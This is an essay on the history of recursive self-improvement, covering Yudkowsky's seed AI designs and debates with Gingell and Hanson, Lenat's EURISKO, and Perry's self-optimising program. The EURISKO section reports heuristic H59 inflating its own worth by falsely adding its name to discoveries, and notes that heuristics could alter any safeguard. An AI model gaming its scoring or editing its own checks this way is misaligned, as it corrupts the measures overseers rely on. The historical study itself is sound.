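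Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, explained the idea with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A person reading the program starts with single lines, builds up to larger structures and soon loses track of the code itself. The person then reasons from memory about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice small features, such as a missing safety check, and large ones, such as how cleanly the code divides into parts. One way to build the module would be to run each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to show the AI what the line does in practice.

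Yudkowsky modeled this on the work of the vision researcher David Marr, who described a series of steps between a flat image and a three-dimensional scene. Marr called the intermediate stage "2½-D", and Yudkowsky told the list that AI needed "2.5D code".

Yudkowsky stressed that a codic cortex perceives code but does not write it. The AI must first notice features of the code, then form a concept such as tic-tac-toe, before it can imagine new code that fits the concept. He wrote that the module is helpless by itself. This makes it a doubtful answer to the architecture bottleneck. Perceiving code directly should help a program find faults and wasted steps, but that is mostly optimisation. Redesign also requires an idea of what to build instead.

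### Gingell's objection

The codic cortex was one part of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design document that describes how to build a seed AI, a term Yudkowsky said he had invented. The document grew out of his reply to More. While listing the properties that would affect an AI's progress, he realised that the list needed its own page. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished version on 7 September in a message headed *SITE*.

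He built the design from domain modules, or "domdules", each of which gives the AI four levels of ability in one domain. Applied to source code, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Represent:** the AI has data structures that mirror the instructions and variables in the code.
- **Notice:** small pieces of program called codelets mark simple facts, for example that two loops do the same calculation.
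- **Understand:** the AI connects these facts with purposes, for example that the second loop is there to check the first.
- **Invent:** the AI starts from a goal and designs code to achieve it, such as a faster check.

On 2 September 1999 Matt Gingell, another member of the list, told Yudkowsky that his design looked like classical AI, with modules full of specialised knowledge around a central model of the world. He was also unimpressed by the self-improvement. He wrote that anyone who had built a program that could understand and improve itself in a novel and open-ended way had already "solved the interesting part of the problem".

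Yudkowsky answered "Precisely" and said that writing such a program was the entire problem of seed AI. But he corrected the description of the modules, saying they contained codelets rather than knowledge and dealt with general matters such as causality and similarity, not cars or the French Revolution. There was no central model of the world, only the combined contents of all the modules.

Yudkowsky agreed with Gingell that the ability to improve without limit is itself most of what people would have to build to make a mind. He thereby gave up the possibility that people could build a mind without understanding minds, by starting with a simple program that improved itself into one. Self-improvement might still explain how a program with that ability becomes superhuman, which More had doubted, but it can't explain how the program gets the ability.

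The next day Gingell wrote to Yudkowsky again, complaining of "hand waving" about how the modules would work together. He suggested having a small team try the approach, and said that if it got no positive result in about a year, it was probably time to reconsider. Yudkowsky had just criticised AI researchers for attempting only what a small team can finish in a year, because he thought a mind needs a complete architecture. Such a design could well fail every small test and still work once complete, but its designers would also have no early warning if it was wrong. Gingell thought designs usually were wrong, having seen many of his own ideas fail once he turned them into programs. He also wondered how anyone who thought the problem so large could hope to finish by 2005.

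### The staged plan

*The Plan to Singularity* sets out a route to a seed AI in stages, most of which would be useful products in their own right:

1. Programmers write Flare, a language that makes it easy to attach notes to code, and Aicore, a basic AI whose modules people write by hand.
2. Later versions build the AI into the language, so that it helps with design and debugging. Copies of the AI around the world share what they learn through a "Planetary AI Pool".
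3. The AI learns to translate any programming language into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. This makes it a self-optimising compiler that can read and optimise all of its own code.
4. The AI's modules learn to connect with each other without human help, and the AI rewrites much of its own code.
5. A research team turns the best version into a full seed AI, called Elisson, on a supercomputer.

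Yudkowsky thought a runaway was possible at the fourth stage but did not expect one. He predicted a "superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but not a new kind of design. This is the architecture bottleneck again. In the plan, people would get the program past it for the fifth stage by explaining every level of the design, and the reasoning behind it, in a form the AI could understand and change.

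Yudkowsky aimed to build a superhuman AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. He set these dates as deadlines, not forecasts, because he feared that nanotechnology would make it possible to destroy humanity and wanted the AI to exist first. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers and a whole AI industry to do most of the work. After the Singularity Institute was created in July 2000, he wrote in a note added to the plan that much of it was obsolete. He now thought a private research team might build the AI in three stages with fewer resources.

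### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky revised the theory several more times. He announced a new edition of *Coding a Transhuman AI* through the Foresight Institute in 2000, and the Singularity Institute published *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* followed in 2002 and is more cautious than the 1998 text.

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky separated the process that makes improvements from the thing it improves. In weak self-improvement, that process stays about the same. Human culture is an example, since it grows faster as knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, but their brains have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, each gain also makes the process more intelligent. A seed AI would undergo strong self-improvement, but it would start out much less intelligent than a person. So human history doesn't show that its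 early progress would be even exponential, and doesn't set an upper limit on its later progress.

When an AI improves one of its modules, it becomes partly responsible for how that module works. If the AI later gets smarter, it may be able to improve the module again. Yudkowsky noted that this second improvement does not necessarily lead to a third. While the AI has written only a few small parts of itself, the gains from improving them again will be small compared with what its programmers achieve.

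He divided the development of self-improvement into four epochs:

| Epoch | How the program improves itself | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| First | It applies a fixed set of routines, like an optimising compiler | The routines find nothing more to do |
| Second | It searches for improvements | Steady gains take exponentially more computing, and it can find only certain kinds |
| Third | It can always see many possible improvements, though perhaps minor ones | Only its programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds |
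| Fourth | Its own changes sometimes make it smart enough to see new kinds | Those changes may not be enough to keep it going |

The list stops before open-ended self-improvement, in which the program no longer needs programmers because each set of improvements makes it smart enough to find the next. Yudkowsky's "ladder question", another form of Brown's question, was whether a program that climbs one rung can see enough from there to reach the next. In 1998 he had guessed that open-ended self-improvement begins when a program understands its own architecture, but he now wrote that nobody knew where it begins or how fast progress would be after that.

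He also accepted Gingell's point in print, writing that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI" and that a program without significant intelligence would stay in the first epoch permanently.

Yudkowsky still did not expect an AI to remain at human level for long. He argued that if people can build an AI and improve it until it equals a person, it would be absurd to say the AI could never learn to make the same kind of improvement. This shows that the AI could contribute to the work, but not that it could continue it alone, because Hall's objection about a single researcher applies here too. Yudkowsky also thought a module for perceiving code might make the AI better than people at programming before it reached human level in general.

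### Goals under self-revision

A program that can redesign its whole architecture can also change its goals. In 1998, Yudkowsky expected such a program to abandon any arbitrary goal, meaning one its programmers had put in without justification. He argued that as the program redesigned itself, its growing knowledge would keep supporting goals that had good reasons behind them. An arbitrary goal would lack this support, so if it faded out at any stage, nothing would restore it.

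Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that, for any seed AI people could design, there is some level beyond which the logical goals are certain to win. Even if there is no such level, he thought they were nearly certain to win in practice. He therefore warned programmers not to try to give an AI permanent goals, which he considered futile and very dangerous. In a 1999 message, he applied the same reasoning to promises. People keep their word on principle because they are fallible and can hurt each other, and he doubted that the emotions behind this would direct the actions of a vastly superhuman mind.

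He did not find this reassuring. He expected a superintelligence to discover a goal that was objectively worth pursuing, but admitted he had no idea what that goal would be. He wrote that "we're dead" if the superintelligence still needed atoms for something and did not consider humans valuable.

The weak point in this argument is that the program would judge a new goal by its present one. Suppose its only goal is to win at chess, and it considers replacing that goal with a more logical one. It would then win fewer games, which its present goal counts against the change, so it would keep the chess goal even though nothing further justifies it. The Alignment Forum's entry gives this as a reason to think that an AI which starts with a friendly goal would keep it. But this protects the goal only from changes whose effects the program can predict. A faulty rewrite could still alter its goals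 by accident, just as a faulty compiler can pass its fault on to the next copy.

By June 2001, Yudkowsky's position had changed greatly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described design features intended to produce a benevolent AI, and treated the differences between AI and human psychology as partly up to the designers. This work would have little point if a superintelligence were going to discard whatever goals its designers chose, as he had argued in 1998.

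### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky had argued that human brains tell us little about a program that rewrites itself. Hanson asked what other evidence there was. People had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, he pointed out, and much of the resulting intelligence lay in their social organisation. He drew three lessons from this history, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 8 September 1998:

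1. Smarter creatures are better at making any particular improvement, but they make the easy and valuable ones first, which counteracts the advantage.
2. Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no one creature improves itself alone.
3. Improvements that are both easy and large are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small ones.

Hanson thought people had learned similar lessons from trying to write AI programs. He therefore asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long series of easy, large improvements to its own design.

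Yudkowsky replied that nothing in nature improves itself in this way. He would use this argument about feedback against Hanson again in December. He argued that in a seed AI each gain either sustains the next or doesn't, so progress will usually be either easy or very hard. He saw the same pattern of "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" even without feedback. In evolution, he saw species stay stable for ages and then change suddenly, as with the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. In AI, he saw a great many failures and a few big successes, including neural networks, Marr's work on vision and EURISKO.

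Hanson (1998) answered two days later, in *Singularity*, that cultures do improve themselves, because they can change what they teach the young. He also thought the jumps in history were in the rate of growth, not in the level reached. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. The dispute continued well beyond the list, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) returned to it at book length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

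Hanson's first point shows that a program won't necessarily take off just because it gets better at improving itself. It doesn't settle whether the program's ability will grow faster than the difficulty of the work, which determines whether k is above or below 1. Yudkowsky later made these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue in a separate paper. Human history is only partial evidence about these returns, since people have improved their methods and institutions but haven't much improved their brains. Yudkowsky had the same worry about his own plan, and wondered whether the Planetary AI Pool would collect all the easy gains in its first two days and then produce nothing interesting.

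The second point is strong against a program working alone, and *The Plan to Singularity* partly concedes it by relying on an entire industry. In 2002 Yudkowsky answered that people cooperate because nobody can have a bigger brain. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. An AI could use extra hardware to become one larger mind instead of a group of separate ones. This may remove the need for colleagues, but the program would still depend on people for chips, electricity and the results of experiments.

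Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agreed that big improvements are rare. Yudkowsky named only five successes in the history of AI. If progress comes as breakthroughs and bottlenecks, each breakthrough should lead to another bottleneck, and the pattern gives no reason to think that architecture would be the last one. Yudkowsky's argument that progress is either easy or very hard also does not show that it will be sudden, because a program whose gains are just large enough to sustain one another may still need months for each.

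Hanson's distinction between growth rates and levels is less of an obstacle to a fast take-off than it looks, because a large enough jump in the growth rate soon has the same effect as a jump in level. An economy that began to double every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson accepted that growth rates might rise again, but he objected to the idea that superhuman AI would arrive within weeks, which would require an enormous rise in the growth rate.

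He also offered a test of whether a few big insights explain most progress in AI. If they do, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at writing AI programs as an expert. Since this is far from true, he concluded that AI depends on many small insights that take years to learn. The test is a little too strict, because the laws of motion also fit on a page and reading them doesn't make anyone an engineer. But it does show that big ideas are not enough without a lot of detailed knowledge, which a seed AI would also have to acquire.

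Hanson added that Lenat himself had drawn this lesson from EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big improvements, and that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. He did this in his next project, Cyc.

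## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University to improve its own methods and then use the better methods to find more improvements. His previous program, AM, had fixed methods and eventually ran out of things to find. EURISKO was an early attempt at the kind of self-improvement Billy Brown later imagined. Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from it in their 1998 exchange.

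### How AM reached the prime numbers

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. The AM program started with 243 heuristics and basic concepts about sets and lists, but no theorem to prove. It used the heuristics to propose new concepts, look for examples of them and rate how interesting they were, and the ratings determined what it worked on next.

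Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, later studied how AM got from sets to number theory. According to Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, it went roughly as follows:

1. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal. It loosened this into a test for whether two lists have the same length.
2. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal. It produced one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that (cat, dog, hat) and (7, 8, 9) both become (T, T, T).
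3. Lists of Ts behave like counting numbers. AM restricted its existing operations to these lists, which gave it addition and multiplication.
4. AM found that some factorisations, but not most, are pairs. One of its heuristics makes a new concept out of any partial overlap like this, and the result led to the prime numbers.
5. AM then restricted addition to primes and looked at the sums. This led it to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

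AM itself had only lists of Ts. Lenat recognised them as numbers and gave them that name, so some of the apparent insight was his.

### Why AM ran dry

Seven years later, in *EURISKO*, a paper on AM's successor, Lenat argued that AM had succeeded partly by luck. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of the concept. For instance, the code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got the code for "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept.

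Small changes worked this well because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in Lisp, so a small change to one has a fair chance of producing another, even if the program making the change has little mathematical knowledge.

This advantage wore off as AM worked. It built new concepts out of earlier ones, and their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. A small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful. AM also needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, but it could not write them. This was what Brown called self-limiting optimisation, because the problems became harder while the methods stayed the same.

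### Making heuristics easy to change

Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as well as sets and numbers. He started in 1976 by letting AM's heuristics work on each other, and "time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts were more than a page of Lisp, so almost any change broke them.

Over the next six years, Lenat divided the blocks into smaller pieces. In EURISKO, each heuristic is a record with dozens of possible labelled slots. One slot holds a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another a more thorough test, and others hold different kinds of action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics again.

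EURISKO stored mathematical concepts, parts of games and heuristics in the same format, so a heuristic could change another heuristic as easily as it could change a concept. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot, and on average did so once for every seven heuristics it found. AM's heuristics could not change one another. However, Lenat himself did most of the redesign that made this possible in EURISKO.

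### One cycle of self-improvement

EURISKO kept an agenda of tasks for each topic, such as games or number theory. It gave each concept and heuristic a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which depended on things like how much computer time it had wasted and how often changes to it had been fruitful. Lenat described one cycle in which the program worked on a heuristic called H12:

1. **Choose a task.** H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything with that record. EURISKO therefore added a task to an agenda: find more general versions of H12. Before starting the top task on an agenda, it checked whether the reasons for the task still held. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, the task went back into the queue.
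2. **Apply heuristics.** H12's quick relevance test required several conditions, joined by AND. One heuristic replaced AND with OR, so that any one condition was enough. This created a new heuristic, H12′.
3. **Score the result.** H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12, but it turned out to be relevant no more often, and the test was not noticeably faster. EURISKO deleted it.
4. **Create or alter a heuristic.** EURISKO then wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another said never to generalise the quick relevance test, and another never to change the main connective in a slot. Since most of these were probably too sweeping, EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and kept records of the results. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

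This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because the new rules change how EURISKO looks for further heuristics. But the rules are prohibitions, so they save EURISKO time on one kind of bad idea without supplying any good ones. A program that learns only rules like these will search the same space with less and less waste.

EURISKO could sometimes find more positive rules. In number theory, it could multiply quickly but took a long time to find all the factorisations of a number. From a couple of cases like this, it derived the rule that if it needs an inverse operation even once, looking for a fast way to compute that inverse is usually worthwhile.

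Such finds were rare. After about 500 hours on mathematics, EURISKO had considered 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, or about one for every 45 hours of running. Lenat reported only the total, so we can't tell whether the later heuristics came faster than the earlier ones. He said that none of the eleven was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

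### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player has a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships and must follow more than 100 pages of rules. The battles are usually simple, and the better fleet wins. If a ship has 50 features and each can take 10 values, there are 10^50 possible ships, too many for any computer to try.

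Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and looked for rules to explain why the winner had won. It tested these rules against past battles and used the ones that held up to guide further changes. Its changes were random at first, but it soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all improved the fleet. It also found a more general rule, that the best choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it.

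The fleet that Lenat entered in the national tournament in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost about 15 ships and the opponent lost about 5, which left 81 ships against 15. After five exchanges, the opponent had no ships left. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, and several opponents resigned almost at once.

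EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the loopholes, but EURISKO designed a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships and won again. Many of its specific heuristics no longer worked, but most of its general ones did. This is some of the best evidence that EURISKO had learned something it could reuse, although only in another version of the same game.

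Lenat did much of the work himself. After roughly every 12 hours of computer time, he looked through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours on the game by the time he wrote his paper, enough for about 100 of these inspections. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". He later told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand, so he hadn't relied on skill at it.

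EURISKO's tournament results are weak evidence for self-improvement because Lenat removed many of the bad heuristics it wrote before they could do much harm. Nobody knows whether it would have kept improving without him. The fleet that came second in 1981 was also similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme, so finding that kind of design did not require a program that rewrites its own heuristics.

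A fairer test would compare runs with and without the learned heuristics. Lenat reported such a comparison in another domain, a simulation of animals evolving. The animals made almost no progress with random mutations, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, for example by changing several related traits together. This shows that the heuristics helped evolve better animals, but not that they helped EURISKO find better heuristics.

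### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why it was so good, so he monitored it. He found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture that received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so got credit even though it had contributed nothing.

EURISKO used a heuristic's worth score as a stand-in for its usefulness. For most heuristics the two matched, because the easiest way to get credit for a discovery was to help make it. But a heuristic could also change the records from which EURISKO calculated its worth. Once a heuristic did this by chance, the scoring system favoured it over every heuristic whose credit came from real contributions. H59 could therefore arise without anyone designing it and without any intent to deceive.

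EURISKO had won at Traveller in much the same way, by exploiting the difference between what the rules rewarded and what makes a good navy. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament. With H59, the loophole was in EURISKO's own scoring, so the result was useless.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This worked, but EURISKO could no longer improve that part of itself. If the protected code evaluated heuristics badly, only Lenat could correct it.

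In another case, EURISKO produced a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the premise that they were terrible. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

### When EURISKO edited its own code

EURISKO could also change some of the ordinary Lisp code it ran on. Lisp has two ways to compare things. EQUAL checks whether their contents match, while EQ does a faster check of whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that EQ often gives the same answer as EQUAL and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few of these changes made the program faster, but most introduced bugs, because two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ.

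Lenat represented EURISKO's main working procedure in a form that the program could change, hoping that it would redesign the procedure. He wrote that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on EURISKO's poor grasp of programming. He compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random change will upset. EURISKO succeeded in changing only functions that he had already divided into small, labelled pieces, and only about half of its own functions were divided in this way.

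### Competing explanations for the stall

Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic, but it describes how EURISKO ran out of things to try in the Traveller game. EURISKO had given the game its own agenda, which got shorter over time. After some days, the program merged what was left into its general agenda for games. The paper doesn't describe a single moment when EURISKO stopped. Lenat later moved on to another project, and he never reported a run in which each improvement led to a larger one.

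*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown, traces AM's success, and the difficulty of repeating it with heuristics, to the relationship between the form of a representation and its content. A program that makes small changes to code will do well only if they produce small, sensible changes in meaning. The drop from 60 lines to 3 supports this explanation, since the same kinds of change failed before it and often worked after it. The explanation also predicts that the program will stall again whenever its concepts outgrow its current slots, unless it finds new kinds of slot quickly enough. Lenat admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the same cases he used them to explain.

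Haase thought that discovery stops when a program can't use its new concepts as material for further ones. His main example was CANONIZE, which AM used only once. It could recognise only a few kinds of pattern, all based on simple changes to lists. Its great discovery was numbers, but these were lists of identical Ts, with no internal structure for it to work on. Haase designed his own program, CYRANO, to store new concepts in the same form as the original ones. His explanation overlaps with Lenat's but suggests a different repair, checking that every method can accept its own results.

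Lenat concluded that EURISKO lacked common sense. According to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, he came to believe that a program needs a critical mass of everyday knowledge before it can search well on its own. He originally intended Cyc to supply this knowledge to EURISKO. It would presumably have helped EURISKO reject silly ideas without Lenat's daily inspections. But in an earlier paper, he had credited part of the program's Traveller success to its lack of common sense, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. So more knowledge might not have helped everywhere.

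Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO could not program new domains, so he used it as his example of the bottleneck at architecture. The record mostly supports him, since people wrote the starting concepts for each domain, including the 146 for Traveller and 200 for Lisp. But EURISKO could extend an existing domain. When it was designing computer chips, the slot that listed a device's parts became too long, and EURISKO divided it into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. AM had even moved from sets into arithmetic, although Lenat had to recognise what it had found.

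These explanations could all be partly right. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out. He called AM a success because it had done something interesting and new, but a "methodological failure" because nobody knew what caused its successes and failures.

### The recovered source code

For decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could do those studies with EURISKO, because he did not release the code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, complained that nobody had reproduced the results and asked whether EURISKO might be a case of "Clever Hans", the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people. The comparison is apt because Lenat often stepped in to help.

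The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it by searching for file names that Lenat had mentioned in his thesis. The files were in SAILDART, an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's old computer system, and were password-protected while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO to run on a modern version of the Lisp system "with almost no changes".

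The recovered code shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, which people had doubted for years, but it doesn't yet show that the program could do what Lenat said. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to compile and start the code but reports no discoveries from running it. According to *Eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller material later. The recovered version may also differ from the one that won, because the files come from Lenat's Stanford account and he did the Traveller runs on Xerox machines.

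A useful experiment would be to run EURISKO on fleet design twice, once with its heuristics fixed and once with the program able to change them, with nobody deleting the bad ones. If the second run found better fleets, self-modification would be part of the reason. If that run also found new heuristics at an increasing rate, this would be the first evidence that EURISKO's improvements could sustain themselves.

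## Michael Perry's self-optimising program and Finney's measure of gain

R. Michael Perry ran a small experiment of this kind for his doctorate in computer science at the University of Colorado, completed in 1984. His program kept or rejected changes to itself according to a numerical score, and he left it alone while it ran, whereas Lenat had regularly deleted EURISKO's bad heuristics by hand. Perry's program stopped improving after two or three rounds.

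Perry described the project in "In Search of the Spike", a 1999 article in the magazine *Cryonics*. He had the idea of snowballing self-improvement in about 1965, while in high school. He later learned that Marvin Minsky had written in 1968 about a similar "spiral of acceleration", which Minsky thought might be hard to restrain.

### Self-improvement as an optimisation problem

In his thesis, *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence*, Perry had to define what makes one program smarter than another. He separated efficacy, which is whether a program ever finds an acceptable answer, from efficiency, which is how long it takes. He then chose problems for which a computer can check any proposed answer, so that even random typing would succeed eventually. This let him ignore efficacy and define a smarter program as one that finds acceptable answers sooner.

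Perry also wanted partial progress to count. A program that fails to prove a theorem may end with no useful result, so he had his solver produce a series of better and better answers. He compared this to car makers, who keep bringing out improved models without ever reaching a final one.

Each problem had four parts. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, they could look like this:

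1. The seed is a starting object, such as a list containing only the first city.
2. The productions program sets out the permitted ways to build new objects, such as adding any city not yet on the list.
3. The termination program puts an object into finished form, for example by adding any missing cities.
4. The evaluator gives each finished tour a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for shorter tours.

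The productions program leaves many choices open, such as which city to add next, and the solver uses its heuristics to make them. With better heuristics, the solver finds short tours sooner.

Perry could describe the search for a better solver in the same format. The seed was the solver itself, and the productions program generated altered versions of it in Lisp. The evaluator was an "IQ" test, which measured a solver's average performance on a set of computer-generated problems. A longer test gave a more reliable score but took more computer time.

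Perry showed that, given unlimited time to search and test, the solvers would approach the best possible intelligence. This guarantee is weak, because a program that tried every possible solver in turn would also meet it. The experiment would show whether self-improvement was faster than trying them all.

### Two or three rounds

Hal Finney read the article and wrote about it to the Extropians list on 5 September. Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, described the two copies of the program as a doctor and a patient, which were not Perry's terms. One round went as follows:

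1. The doctor and the patient start out identical.
2. The doctor changes the patient's heuristics.
3. The patient works on test problems for a fixed time, and its results determine its IQ score. The doctor uses the score to decide what to change next.
4. The improved patient replaces the doctor, and the next round begins.

The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX 11-780, a computer of the late 1970s. The program produced a version of itself with a different mix of heuristics and a higher IQ score, and Perry then started again from that version. After two or three rounds, he had a solver that could not improve itself further in the time allowed. He thought it was still far from practical value.

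Perry kept the travelling salesman problem out of the IQ test, although Finney gave it as an example of the test problems. Perry used it as a separate check, which makes it better evidence. The improved solver usually found a shorter tour than the original in the same number of steps, so some of the improvement carried over to a problem that had played no part in choosing it. But the steps could take different amounts of time. When Perry compared the solvers by computer time, the improved one was clearly better only if both started with a very simple heuristic, so some of its advantage came from doing more work in each step.

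Perry wondered how his program would do on a faster computer. By 1999 he owned a PC that he believed was 10,000 times faster than the VAX, although the speeds he gave for the two machines imply a factor of 100,000. Even at the lower figure, 90 minutes on the PC would equal almost two years on the VAX. He said he intended to try it, but the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Dr. R. Michael Perry*, lists no later work on the project.

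### Whether a better solver is a better improver

Perry had expected self-improvement to snowball because he thought a smarter solver would also be better at improving solvers. He later decided this argument had a weakness. Suppose a solver called Pete spends 24 hours improving itself and becomes a smarter one called Joe. If Joe and an unimproved copy of Pete both start a month-long problem, Pete can spend the first day turning itself into Joe and finish only a day after Joe does. Perry concluded that self-improvement has a built-in limit and that Minsky's worry about restraining it was unnecessary.

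His example shows that Joe has only a day's lead over Pete. It doesn't limit how much self-improvement can achieve, because Pete benefits from it too. If Pete would need a year to solve the problem without changing himself, becoming Joe first saves him about eleven months. Snowballing self-improvement would consist of repeated savings like this one.

A more serious gap is that Perry's article reports no comparison of how well Pete and Joe improve a solver. Solving test problems and improving a solver are different jobs, so a program may get better at one but not the other. Perry could have tested this by having Pete and Joe each try to improve the same solver for the same length of time.

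Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a program much like Perry's. The program prompts a language model for improved versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores best. It then does the same to its own code, scoring each new version by how well that version improves solutions to other tasks. The design rests on Perry's assumption that a program that is good at improving other things is more likely to be good at improving itself.

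The results so far are mixed. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of such experiments, STOP's rewritten improver was better than the original with the language model GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The review also covers a test in which a machine-discovered program and a human-designed one each acted as the improver three times, from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference.

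*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares language models in programs that rewrite their own code, and finds that size and specialisation in coding are not enough to predict which will improve themselves best. A model can be good at changing code but poor at working out why the program failed.

### Local optima

Finney did not take Perry's result as proof that self-improvement can't work. The program had few heuristics and could change only to a limited extent, and Perry had deliberately made its starting version crude. But Finney saw two problems that might also affect more ambitious programs.

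One was that the program could get stuck at a local optimum. Perry had pictured his search as climbing a hill, where each point is a possible solver and its height is its score. A program that only moves uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one exists elsewhere. To reach the higher hill, it would have to pass through worse versions of itself or make a very large jump.

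Finney noted that people can easily see when a simple program is stuck in this way, because they can think of strategies it can't. They may be unable to see it in a program as intelligent as themselves. He thought people were probably "just as limited as Mike's little Lisp programs", and he knew of no way to work out how likely a self-improving AI was to get trapped.

On 7 September, Yudkowsky replied that a real seed AI would recognise that it was at a local optimum and think its way out. He argued that a system that couldn't do this probably couldn't understand its own design at all. But recognising a local optimum is easier than escaping it. A program can try every small change and find that none helps, without finding a large change that would. Yudkowsky's reply also comes close to defining a seed AI as a program that doesn't get stuck. Under that definition, no failure can count against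 seed AI, and the question becomes whether anyone can build one.

Matt Gingell doubted there was a general solution. He pointed out that a program can learn search heuristics from its earlier searches, but that learning them is probably another hill-climbing search, which can also get stuck. Rik van Riel suggested running many searches at once, copying the successful ones, dropping the worst and making random changes to a tenth of them. Gingell answered that he had tried something similar with simulated organisms, and populations of one or two thousand had still got stuck.

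Gingell also asked why evolution hadn't got stuck, and Hall later used the same observation as an argument for optimism. Evolution builds on existing structures, and the number of possibilities grows as those structures become more complex, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall inferred that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might be able to copy. This is a good reason to think a long series of improvements is possible, but a weaker reason to expect a fast one, since evolution took billions of years.

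### Finney's intelligence gain

Finney's other concern was that a program may become harder to improve as it gets smarter. He borrowed the idea of gain from physics, where it measures how much larger a system's output is than its input. His version was:

Intelligence gain = how much smarter a change makes the program / how much more complicated it makes it

If a change makes a program 50% smarter but only 25% more complicated, the gain is 2, and Finney expected each step to make a bigger one possible. If getting X% smarter makes the program 2X% more complicated, the gain is 0.5. The code it has to improve then gets harder to understand faster than the program gets smarter.

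The effect builds up over several rounds. The table shows the program's intelligence divided by its complexity. Both start at 1, and each is assumed to change by a fixed percentage per round.

| Smarter each round by | More complicated each round by | Gain | Intelligence divided by complexity after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 2.49 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
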